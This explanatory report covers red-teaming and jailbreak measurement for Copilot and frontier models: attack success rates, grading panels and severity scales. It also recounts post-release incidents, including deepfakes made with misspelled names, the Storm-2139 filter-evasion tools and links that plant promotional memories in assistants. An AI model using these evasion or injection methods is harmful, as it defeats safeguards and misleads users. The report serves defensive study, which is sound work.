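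Kumar and Maple's study of GitHub Copilot took its requests from public benchmarks, and the results in chat alone would have given a developer good reason to feel reassured. The failures appeared only when the researchers considered how people use the product, which is the red team's part of the job.

A successful red-team attack proves that a failure exists, but it doesn't show how common the failure is among ordinary users. An unsuccessful search proves even less, since the testers may have run out of time or ideas. A benchmark at least shows how a model did on a known set of questions, and testers can repeat it on later versions.

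Developers can turn each failure a red team finds into a test and rerun it after every update. SecurityBrief US reported in September 2026 that Microsoft's RAMPART system does this. Microsoft has also released ASSERT, which turns a written description of how an AI system should behave into tests. Such tests can show whether an old failure has returned, but they gradually reveal less about new ones, because developers fix what the tests measure and attackers switch to other methods.

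### Testers from outside the company

A company's own testers may share its blind spots, and few companies employ experts on biological weapons or speakers of dozens of languages. Microsoft says in its 2026 transparency report that it worked with ten outside firms on general AI risks over the previous year. It also worked with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in the most severe dangers, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

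Universities have a looser role. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced the External Red Team Alliance, which gives money to 18 university laboratories on six continents. The laboratories can spend it as they like, and Microsoft says it doesn't want to steer their results towards the needs of its products. The sums may be modest, as NYU (2026) reported a gift of $25,000 to its research group, which would pay for only a small part of a researcher's time. In a separate part of the programme, Microsoft is recruiting specialists in particular languages, regions and types of attack to join its red-team operations. These specialists are more likely to affect a product before release, because they will work directly on the tests.

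Governments can contribute knowledge that companies lack. On May 5, 2026, Microsoft announced agreements with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, testing for national security dangers depends on the expertise of these institutes and the agencies they work with. An official with access to secret intelligence about weapons can judge whether an answer would help an attacker, but a company usually can't, and the government can't simply share the intelligence with it.

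Under the British agreement, the two sides will develop ways to test for dangerous abilities and to measure how well safeguards work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* adds a third subject, how chat assistants respond to users in sensitive situations, which is close to the AI Red Team's work on distress. The American agreement focuses on adversarial testing, including shared data and methods that would let testers repeat each other's work.

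These agreements are mainly about research. Neither side has promised that AISI will test every new version of Copilot, be able to delay a release or publish what it finds. The May announcement refers to tests of Microsoft's own frontier models, but Copilot also uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic. By September, Microsoft said the work covered its "AI models and systems", including attempts to get past safeguards. This wider description would also cover failures of a whole product, such as EchoLeak.

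### Who decides what to test and what to publish?

Even with outside help, Microsoft decides which products its red team examines, which harms it looks for, when the work is finished and what to make public. It has published its general method, a handful of examples and the number of operations its AI Red Team carried out, which was more than 100 in 2025. It hasn't published a list of the Copilot products it tested or the share of attacks that succeeded against each. Customers can't tell from the number of operations whether Copilot did well in any of them. An operation could take a few days or a few months, and a larger number might reflect more products rather than more careful tests.

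Microsoft has a clear interest in choosing favourable examples, and its published cases tend to end with a repair and a successful release. Readers don't learn how often the testers advised against a release, or how often the company went ahead anyway. Microsoft concedes part of the problem in its announcement of the university alliance, which says that most AI safety testing still takes place inside individual organisations, and in its summary of the red team's lessons, which lists the need for standards that would make findings more transparent.

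Some of this secrecy is justified. A detailed report of an unrepaired weakness would show attackers how to exploit it, and even after a repair the same method may work on another company's product. Kumar and Maple withheld their prompts for that reason, although they had no product to protect. Internal testers can also see source code, system messages and unfinished versions that a company would hesitate to show to outsiders. With that access, they can find more weaknesses than outsiders who test only the finished product, and find them early enough for the developers to change the design.

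Those reasons justify withholding the attacks, but not all the results. Kumar and Maple published their success rates, the models and the period of their tests without revealing their method. Cisco disclosed its sample sizes and its limits. Microsoft could similarly publish the version of Copilot tested, the types of harm, the number of attempts and the share that succeeded before and after repairs. It would need to explain these figures carefully, because a skilled red team should find more failures than a weak one, and a company shouldn't look worse for hiring better testers.

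Even with publication, the company would still decide the scope of testing, so the role of governments matters. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), a set of policy proposals from December, argues that the law should require government testing of the most advanced models before release, in addition to companies' own tests and independent third-party assessments, with more outside scrutiny as the risk increases. Under such a law, developers would no longer decide whether to test these models. But the law would cover only the most advanced models, and an assistant built on an older one could still leak a user's email. Finding most of the failures that the AI Red Team looks for in Copilot would still be left to Microsoft, or to other people after release.

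## How are jailbreaks counted and graded?

Even if Microsoft published success rates for Copilot, readers would need to know how the testers had counted. An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. This choice can make a large difference. In the automated Crescendo tests on GPT-4, the attack succeeded in 56.2% of runs but on 98% of tasks, each of which had ten runs. The rate also depends on which requests the testers chose, how much the attacker could spend and who judged the answers.

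### Requests, attacks and budgets

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from hate speech to cybersecurity. Franco, who works at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, began in June 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and later added the newer Fable 5.1. Software disguised or reworded each request in several ways. These are the results for Opus 4.8:

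| Kind of attack | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, which develops several rewordings and drops the weak ones | 7,826 | 8.52% |
| PAIR, which rewords a prompt after each refusal | 4,346 | 7.66% |
| Persuasion, which rewords the request once | 7,826 | 3.00% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | 46,956 | 0.17% |

Pooling all four attacks gives a success rate of about 2.0%, because the disguises rarely work and make up 70% of the attempts. Without them, the rate for the same model is about 6.2%. A developer could therefore publish a reassuring average by including many attacks that rarely work. Franco avoids this problem by comparing the models only on tree search and persuasion, the two attacks that all three models faced in full. On those, Fable 5 failed 2.72% of the time, Opus 4.8 5.76% and Fable 5.1 8.19%.

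The choice of requests matters just as much. Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 45.6% of attempts concerning psychological manipulation but only about 1% of those concerning privacy. The choice of requests also explains why Fable 5 resisted every attack that FAR.AI ran but gave 620 harmful answers in Franco's tests. FAR.AI asked for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, while Franco's collection covers far more subjects, including copyright infringement and financial advice. Fable 5 did worst on misinformation, giving harmful answers to 21.7% of attempts. In Franco's total, a harmful answer about copyright infringement or financial advice counts as much as one about ransomware.

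MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, argues that the makers of a benchmark should be able to justify what it covers, reproduce the test and explain the failures. It has started with a scheme that sorts single-prompt attacks by how they manipulate a model and assigns each attack to exactly one category. Such a scheme would help a reader notice if, say, 70% of the attempts in a test were of one kind.

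Readers can learn little from a success rate about the money or time a jailbreak takes unless the testers also report the attacker's resources. FAR.AI measured the cost in dollars, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. Other testers count the hours an expert needs. Results also depend on the quality of the attacking software. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two models, so part of Fable 5.1's higher failure rate may come from a better attacker. Franco has not rerun the Fable 5 tests to check.

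### What repeated attempts add up to

Suppose that each attempt has a probability p of success and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. The probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers average one success per 100 attempts, but some will succeed two or three times and others not at all, which is why the chance is below 100%. With 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 95%.

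Testers can use the same formula to estimate how high the success rate could still be when every test fails. If the true rate is 1%, the chance that 300 independent tests all fail is about 5%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. If all 300 fail, testers can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate is 3 divided by the number of tests. To show that an attack works less than once in 10,000 attempts, testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row.

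In Franco's results, persuasion produced no confirmed harmful answers from Fable 5 on roughly 300 requests about intellectual property. That is a good result, but it is compatible with a failure rate of 1%.

A success rate of zero also applies only to the attacks that were tested. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their comparison is strong evidence that GLM-5.3 is easier to misuse, but it doesn't show how Claude would fare against more complex attacks.

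Some testers now state the number of attempts beside the result. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, gives the "chance of a break within one attempt" for 54 models. In November 2026, the figure for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against the OpenAI model and a 95% chance against Google's. Real attempts are seldom independent, so these 50-attempt figures are only illustrations.

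### Why real attempts are not independent

Requests differ in difficulty. If a model always answered one harmful request out of 100 and always refused the other 99, the average success rate would be 1%, but an attacker who wanted one of the 99 would never get it, however many times they tried. A tester who tried the same request 300 times would learn almost nothing about the rest. The Crescendo results show a milder form of this. If every run against GPT-4 had had a 56.2% chance of success on every task, the chance of all ten runs failing on a given task would have been about one in 4,000. All ten runs did fail on one of the 50 tasks, which suggests that it was harder than average.

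Successes also tend to come early. In Franco's three-step tree search, the first step produced 364 of the 670 successes against Fable 5.1 and 247 of the 477 against Fable 5. If each step had offered the same small chance of success, the first would have produced only about a third. A request that the model still refuses after the first few rewordings is likely to be one it refuses firmly, so extrapolating from a single-attempt success rate to hundreds of attempts can exaggerate the danger.

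Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. PAIR and tree search use each refusal to write a better prompt, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. More importantly, attackers can reuse a method that works, and others can copy it without repeating its inventor's failed attempts. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every dangerous subject that FAR.AI tested.

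The provider can also change an attacker's chances by suspending an account after repeated suspicious requests or by blocking a method once it becomes known. For these reasons, 300 failed jailbreak attempts support the 1% limit only if they resemble a random sample of what attackers will try. Three hundred versions of one trick are not such a sample, and attackers have no reason to choose their methods at random.

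### How the judge changes the number

In their GitHub Copilot study, Kumar and Maple judged by hand whether 816 answers were harmful. Franco's tests produced tens of thousands of answers, so language models graded them in two stages. A fast scorer marked possible jailbreaks during the attack. Five models from five companies then graded each marked answer, and Franco counted it as a jailbreak only if at least four classified it as harmful.

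The second stage greatly lowered the success rate in some tests. In the PAIR attacks on Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the answers that the scorer had marked. With the scorer alone, the success rate would have been about 49% instead of 7.66%. But in the tree search on Fable 5.1, the panel confirmed 93.8% of the marked answers, so readers can't correct single-judge results by a fixed proportion.

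The judges also disagreed with one another. Of the 6,840 marked answers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro called 66.5% harmful and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. Franco kept every vote, which makes it possible to see what the headline would have been under other rules. These are the rates for tree search and persuasion together:

| Judges who must call the answer harmful | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
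|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least three | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least four (Franco's rule) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Opus 4.8's rate is more than seven times as high under the loosest rule as under the strictest, though its answers are the same. Fable 5 comes out safest under every rule. Opus 4.8 looks slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if one vote is enough and much better if the vote must be unanimous, so anyone who quotes that comparison should state the rule. The unanimous figures depend heavily on Gemini, the strictest judge, because an answer can't count without its vote.

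An earlier version of the study had only three judges, one of which confirmed 99% to 100% of the cases it reviewed. Its vote carried almost no information, so the panel effectively had two judges. Adding judges helps only if they can tell harmful answers from harmless ones.

Judges can miss harmful answers or flag harmless ones. Harmful answers that the first scorer missed never reached the panel, which is why Franco describes the rates as lower bounds. That description holds only if the panel rarely confirms harmless answers as harmful, and nobody has checked its decisions by hand on a large scale. In a small sample that Franco read, about a fifth of the confirmed answers began with a refusal, a defence or an educational remark. Most of these went on to supply what the user had asked for, so a judge that read only the opening would have wrongly counted them as safe.

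A model can also lower attackers' success rate by replying less often. Opus 4.8 gave some reply to 91.0% of the attempts and Fable 5 to 56.1%. Among the attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded about equally often against both, at 10.13% for Opus 4.8 and 9.74% for Fable 5. Persuasion succeeded less often against Fable 5, the newer model, at 0.69% compared with 3.07% for Opus 4.8. Withholding a reply is a good defence against an attacker, and the overall rate correctly measures how often attackers get what they want, but it doesn't show how many harmless requests the model also turned away.

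Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that measures whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. A model has to do both to score well, because one that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. The index combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques.

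### Does a jailbroken model still answer well?

Many of the answers that judges count as harmful would be of little use to an attacker if jailbreaking made the model much less capable. Earlier researchers had found that complicated jailbreaks make a model less capable, an effect they called the jailbreak tax. Zhu, Wang and colleagues measured this tax on five Claude models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026).

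The researchers, all at Anthropic, collected 28 jailbreaks from its bug bounty programme, expert red teams and published research. They applied each one to questions from five multiple-choice tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning, which stood in for requests about biological weapons. Because these questions have known answers, no judge had to estimate whether a reply was useful. For each pairing of jailbreak and test, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

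When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the models, lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average, while Opus 4.6 with its reasoning set to maximum lost 7.7%. Many of the jailbreaks disguised the text in a code that the weaker model often failed to decode, so it never reached the scientific question. The stronger model could decode the question and still answer it. The strongest jailbreak in the study got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers almost every time while barely reducing the most capable model's performance.

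Averaged over all the models, the jailbreaks lowered performance by 21.8% on the test that demanded the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that relied mainly on recall. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, some of the jailbreaks lowered the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Zhu and colleagues treat the link between reasoning and larger losses as suggestive, because they used only five benchmarks, which also differ in subject and length.

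Choosing the right answer from a list is easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work, so the 7.7% figure probably understates how much ability a jailbroken model would lose on a real project. The agent test supports this. Even so, the trend is bad for defenders, because the models most worth jailbreaking lose the least ability. The researchers recommend that developers of advanced models not rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe to release. Their conclusion is more credible because their company would have benefited from the opposite one.

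### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Counting jailbreaks gives a useless trick the same weight as a dangerous method. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) divides jailbreaks by how far they get. A minor jailbreak gets a request through the classifiers' margin of safety but doesn't reach anything the company really wants to prevent. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific kind of harmful help. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which means the attacker doesn't have to find a new method for each step of a plan.

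Researchers at Amazon used a jailbreak to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The finding led to the model's temporary withdrawal. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the demonstration, even the small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic therefore classed the jailbreak as minor.

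Comparing the output with what weaker models can produce is a sensible test that others can repeat. It shows that these particular outputs gave an attacker nothing new, but finding out whether the same method could have obtained something more dangerous would take further attacks. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but the company was grading a failure of its own product when its access to the market was at stake.

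### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. The scores of 8.6 and 8.8 for two of the Copilot flaws described earlier are CVSS scores. Jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent, so a company and a government could disagree about whether the same finding was an emergency. Anthropic has been working on a shared scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It published an early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, at the start of July 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

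The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes, including capability gain and breadth. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up an expert's work, where misuse would have severe consequences. The score falls if an attacker would need expertise to pick the working answers out of many bad ones. Breadth is how many different tasks and targets the method works for, and a method that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.

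The other two axes concern how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. Ease of weaponization measures how much effort it takes to turn the method into a working attack, so a jailbreak that succeeds on the first or second try scores higher than one that takes skilled prompting and many retries. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could find or obtain the method. A public method gets the full score, while one that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted researcher is keeping secret, gets 0.

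Adding the scores gives one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is 0, the grader stops there and assigns CJS-0, however easy or well known the method is. Otherwise, graders may not lower the calculated level, but they may raise it, for instance if the provider has no quick way to fix the problem or if the jailbreak has produced a critical flaw in widely used software.

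Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, which many Java programs use to record their activity. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, the flaw let attackers run almost any code on affected systems, and an estimated 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak would be serious if it got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could. The same discovery today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell and an attacker would no longer need the model.

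Log4Shell's CVSS score of 10, the maximum, describes the flaw and not what an attacker gains by hearing about it from a model. Measuring that gain makes sense for a provider deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it also means that one company's weak safeguards can lower the grade of another company's jailbreaks. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyber exploits on its own and is easy to misuse. Once attackers have such a model, a jailbreak that gets similar help from Claude adds less to what they can do, so its score for capability gain should fall, even though the attacks are no less harmful.

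Discoverability has a similar weakness, because a grader can know that a researcher has kept a method secret but not whether anyone else has found it. The grade may be too low until the method is seen in an attack. Publishing the method would raise the grade, which gives providers another argument for asking researchers to keep it secret.

### What the scale leaves out

The draft is meant only for the cybersecurity harms that Anthropic's cyber classifiers are meant to stop. These exclude most financial crime, as well as scams that involve no malware, though Anthropic has other safeguards for some of these subjects. A provider couldn't extend the scale to every kind of harmful output just by changing the examples.

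Capability gain is a poor measure of harm for self-harm requests. Most information about methods of suicide is already public, so an answer that supplied it would score 0 for capability gain and the grading would stop at CJS-0. But an assistant that encourages a user in crisis to attempt suicide, or helps them plan it, is dangerous even if the same facts are in a library. A useful grade would have to consider how vulnerable the likely users are and whether they could get the harmful reply without special skill.

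Capability gain would again give the wrong result for sexual imagery of children, because the output is itself the harm. A single picture can injure a real child whose likeness it uses, and possessing it is a crime in many countries. Another picture is still harmful even if other programs can already make such pictures. Ease of use and discoverability would still be relevant, since they affect how many people could produce the images.

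These gaps matter because such failures are not rare in tests. Tree search succeeded most often in the child safety category, at 18.6% against Opus 4.8 and 10.2% against Fable 5. That category includes attempts to groom children and to get around age checks, as well as sexual content. Franco could count those answers, but the CJS scale cannot grade them.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a broader scheme, a score from 0 to 10 that a bug bounty programme uses to rank jailbreaks in any subject. The score depends on how many models and companies a method affects, how many subjects it works for and how dangerous the output is. Counting companies is a useful addition because a method that works on several assistants will still work on the others after one is fixed. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry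 body, proposed a CVSS-style rating in November 2026 that covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These factors closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes.

A common scale would still need someone to apply it. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, has reported jailbreaks to many developers. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, which he co-wrote, says that the companies listen but dispute how severe a finding is, and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Agreed criteria would make such disputes easier to follow, but the provider would still make the final decision unless an outside body did the grading.

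## What is found after release, and by whom?

After release, an assistant has far more users than any red team could imitate. Most of them aren't looking for failures, but some come across them while doing something else. Hobbyists try to get past the filters for fun or to make forbidden pictures, criminals look for something to sell, and security researchers look for flaws that will earn them money or a reputation. Some of the provider's own staff watch for abuse, and others test products they aren't assigned to. Journalists often hear of a failure from one of these groups and make it public.

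### Bing Chat's first weeks

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot, which later became Copilot, to its Bing search engine and opened it to a limited group of users. Microsoft (2023) wrote that it had used "state-of-the-art methods" before release to find, measure and reduce possible harms, and that it expected to learn more as more people used the product. *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's series of posts about the preview, reports that the first users came from more than 169 countries.

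About a week after the launch, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published an account of a long conversation in which Bing declared its love for him. GeekWire reported that the exchange unsettled him so much he couldn't sleep. Microsoft said such problems tended to arise in sessions of 15 or more questions, when Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into answers outside its "designed tone". It also admitted it hadn't fully foreseen people using a search tool for social entertainment. That may be why testing before release didn't prevent the problem, since someone testing a search engine has little reason to chat with it for two hours.

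Microsoft then limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its answer as one turn. According to its data, most users found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The limit was a deterministic safeguard because it ended a session regardless of what the user typed. It would also have interrupted the longer Crescendo attacks, which ran for up to ten rounds.

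However, the limit also ended harmless conversations, and Microsoft soon relaxed it. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* describes an increase from ten turns per session to 15. Microsoft had said the trouble began at that length, so by then the company must have been relying mainly on other safeguards.

### Deepfakes and Microsoft Designer

In January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift, made without her consent, spread widely on Twitter. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to the forum 4chan and to a Telegram channel whose members used Designer, Microsoft's image generator.

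These users were jailbreaking as a game. Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024) reports that Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, found that 4chan users had spent weeks in daily competitions to find words that got past the filters of popular image generators, including Designer and OpenAI's DALL-E. A competition like this is an effective way to search even if no participant has much skill, because many people try many wordings and everyone can copy the ones that work.

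Fortune (2024) reported that one loophole was to misspell celebrities' names slightly. The filter apparently looked for the correct spelling, while the image model could still match the misspelled name to the right person. Encoded requests work because of the same mismatch between filter and model.

Microsoft closed the loophole after 404 Media's first report. It did not confirm that Designer had produced the Swift images. It told GeekWire that their origin was unclear but that it had strengthened its safety systems "out of extreme caution". The fix is good evidence that the loophole existed, but its connection to the Swift images depends on what journalists and researchers saw in the forums.

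### Shane Jones's warnings

Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, didn't work on Copilot Designer but tested it in his spare time, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). Unlike the forum users, who had to work to get forbidden pictures, Jones got some without asking for them. In O'Brien's *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (2024), he says the tool sometimes responded to the prompt "car accident" by adding a sexually objectified woman. Jones also reported violent scenes, underage drinking and drug use, political bias and misuse of trademarks.

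People who want forbidden pictures already ask for them in their prompts, so they are unlikely to find or report this kind of failure. An ordinary user might see one strange picture and try again. Jones spent months on the problem, so he could see a pattern in the pictures.

He told Microsoft about his findings in December 2023 and asked it to withdraw the product. Microsoft did not, and advised him to contact OpenAI, which made the DALL-E 3 model used in Copilot Designer. He did so, and also posted an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. He deleted the letter after a manager told him that the legal department demanded its removal. He then took his concerns to US senators, and on March 6, 2024, he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. Microsoft responded that it appreciated his efforts and had recommended that he use its internal reporting channels.

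Two days later, The Decoder reported that Copilot was blocking the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (a reference to cannabis), which had all produced disturbing pictures. Copilot also refused to show children or teenagers as assassins with assault rifles, and warned users that they would lose access after repeated violations. It still produced pictures of violent car crashes and Disney characters. Microsoft attributed the changes to "continuously monitoring, making adjustments, and putting additional controls in place", in a statement to CNBC that GZERO Media quoted.

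Blocking a phrase is quick, but it doesn't correct a model that adds violence nobody requested. Rewording the prompt might produce the same picture, and a campaigner who wants a harmless "pro choice" poster gets a refusal. Jones told O'Brien that the core problem was in DALL-E 3, but that ChatGPT users didn't get the same harmful pictures from it because OpenAI had added different safeguards. If he was right, Microsoft could have fixed much of the problem in its own product without waiting for OpenAI to change the model.

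Jones also asked for an independent review of how Microsoft handles reports of AI incidents. An artist, Josh McDuffie, complained about the process too. According to The Decoder, he had found a way to make Copilot Designer produce gory pictures of politicians, and said he had been reporting it to Microsoft for weeks without a reply.

### Storm-2139

Microsoft's own staff discovered a more organised form of abuse in late July 2024. Someone was using a stolen API key, a code that identifies a paying customer's software, to make sexual images of celebrities. According to Microsoft, its AI incident team cancelled the key but soon saw more stolen keys on an anonymous message board. The company named the network behind the scheme Storm-2139.

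Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several prices; and users, who made the images. The network sold access to the Azure OpenAI Service, along with instructions for producing forbidden content. Its members collected keys that some customers had left exposed on public websites. Using someone else's key weakens account monitoring because the suspicious activity appears under an innocent customer's name.

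Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) describes how the software helped users get past the filters. It gave people who couldn't write code a simple screen for requesting images, and it showed them when Azure had rejected a prompt for its content. It also tried to stop Azure from rewriting prompts to make them safer. So users could try one wording after another and learn what the filters missed. Microsoft alleges that the network made thousands of harmful images this way.

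The complaint alleges both theft of access and evasion of safeguards. Of the seven unnamed users it lists, four allegedly made harmful images, while the other three gained access but do not seem to have produced anything forbidden. Most of Microsoft's legal claims could apply to someone who stole access and made only harmless images. But Microsoft also argued that evading the content filters broke a copyright law against circumventing technical protections. That argument could matter when someone jailbreaks an assistant through a legitimate account.

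Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024, and a court allowed it to seize a website important to the operation. After the court unsealed the case in January, members of the network began to blame one another. Some sent tips to Microsoft's lawyers, while others published the lawyers' personal information. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who it believed were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) also reported.

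Masada writes in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that Microsoft also cut off the network's access, strengthened its own safeguards, blocked the rewording tricks it had found, and helped the affected customers protect their accounts. Labels that Microsoft's software embeds in AI-generated images helped investigators trace the origin of many of the pictures, although the network's software could remove these labels.

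This account comes from one side of a lawsuit, and Microsoft has an interest in presenting its response as effective. Its evidence that the suit disrupted the network is mostly how members reacted. The company acknowledged that "no disruption is complete in one day". Still, the case shows that monitoring can find abuse that the people making the pictures have no reason to report. It also shows that a jailbreak can be sold to people who lack the skill to invent one.

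### Businesses that plant memories

Companies that want customers may also exploit an assistant. The Microsoft warning mentioned earlier, about links that plant recommendations in an assistant's memory, came from a search for links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts that tried to plant a promotional memory. The prompts came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law, and one of the businesses sold security products.

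Free tools for making such links helped the practice spread. Their makers advertise them as a way to get AI assistants to mention a website more often. A business owner who uses one may consider it ordinary marketing, but someone who later asks the assistant for medical or financial advice doesn't know that a company has influenced the answer. Many of the websites carry comments from the public, and Microsoft warns that an assistant that has learned to trust a site may trust those comments too.

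Individual users would probably not have found this pattern, because a biased recommendation looks like any other. Microsoft could see it because it examined links sent to many people. Its figures count attempts, not how many people clicked or how often the assistant stored the memory. The researchers say the effect varied between assistants and over time. They also saw such links on websites, but the count of 50 prompts covers only email.

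Microsoft lists several protections in its products, including filters for known injection patterns, a page where users can view and delete memories, and the separation of the user's instructions from outside content. Separation helps when a web page contains the hidden instruction, but it helps less against these links, which put the instruction where the user's own words would go, as in CoSnitch. Microsoft also says that some behaviours reported in Copilot no longer work.

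### What Microsoft pays for

Companies encourage outsiders to report flaws privately by paying bug bounties for useful reports. Microsoft (2023) announced its first AI bounty in October 2023, starting with Bing's AI features and offering awards of up to $15,000. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft launches AI bounty program to find vulnerabilities* lists what the company wanted researchers to look for, including ways to reveal Bing's internal prompts and get around its chat limits and rules.

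The present programme pays more but covers less of this territory. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers between $250 and $30,000 for security flaws in consumer Copilot. Together with Microsoft's severity guide for AI systems, its rules lead to very different treatment for findings that might all appear in the press as "jailbreaks":

| Finding | Rating | Usual maximum award |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions steal another user's data without a click | Critical | $8,000 |
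| The same theft, but the victim has to click | Important | $4,000 |
| An injected prompt affects only the person who wrote it | None without wider security impact | Usually nothing |
| A user extracts the system message | Not a vulnerability | Usually nothing |
| Copilot gives a harmful answer | No severity rating | Usually nothing |

The top award of $30,000 is for conventional flaws such as critical code injection, in which an attacker gets a system to run their code. Microsoft can pay more than the listed amounts for an unusually serious finding. Microsoft 365 Copilot has a separate bounty, which offers the same maximum as the consumer programme for manipulating a model's answers. It pays nothing for moderate flaws of this kind, which can earn up to $1,000 in the consumer programme.

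A harmful answer alone therefore doesn't count as a security vulnerability at Microsoft. People can still report one through the same website, and staff decide whether to investigate. They consider how detailed the answer is, whether the information is already available and how the user interacted with the model. An answer about biological weapons, for example, has to contain information that isn't readily available to the public. The security team can't accept reports of sexual material involving children. Users have to submit those reports through the product or a separate reporting page.

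There are practical reasons for this distinction. A data leak has a victim and often a specific repair, while a model's answers vary by chance, and a bounty for every bad one could attract thousands of similar reports. Microsoft also usually pays nothing for types of flaws it is already trying to fix more broadly. But these rules encourage paid researchers to look for leaks such as EchoLeak and offer little reward for the kind of work Jones did, because his car-accident pictures didn't harm anyone's account or expose anyone's data.

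After Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, it opened a programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks. Researchers don't have to show that another user lost data.

OpenAI's general bug bounty, which began in 2023, excluded the content of a model's answers unless the problem also affected security. In 2025, OpenAI separately offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that could get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Participants had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Microsoft still directs people who find flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, so someone who gets a harmful answer from Copilot may have to work out which company is responsible before reporting it.

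### Should researchers publish a jailbreak before it is repaired?

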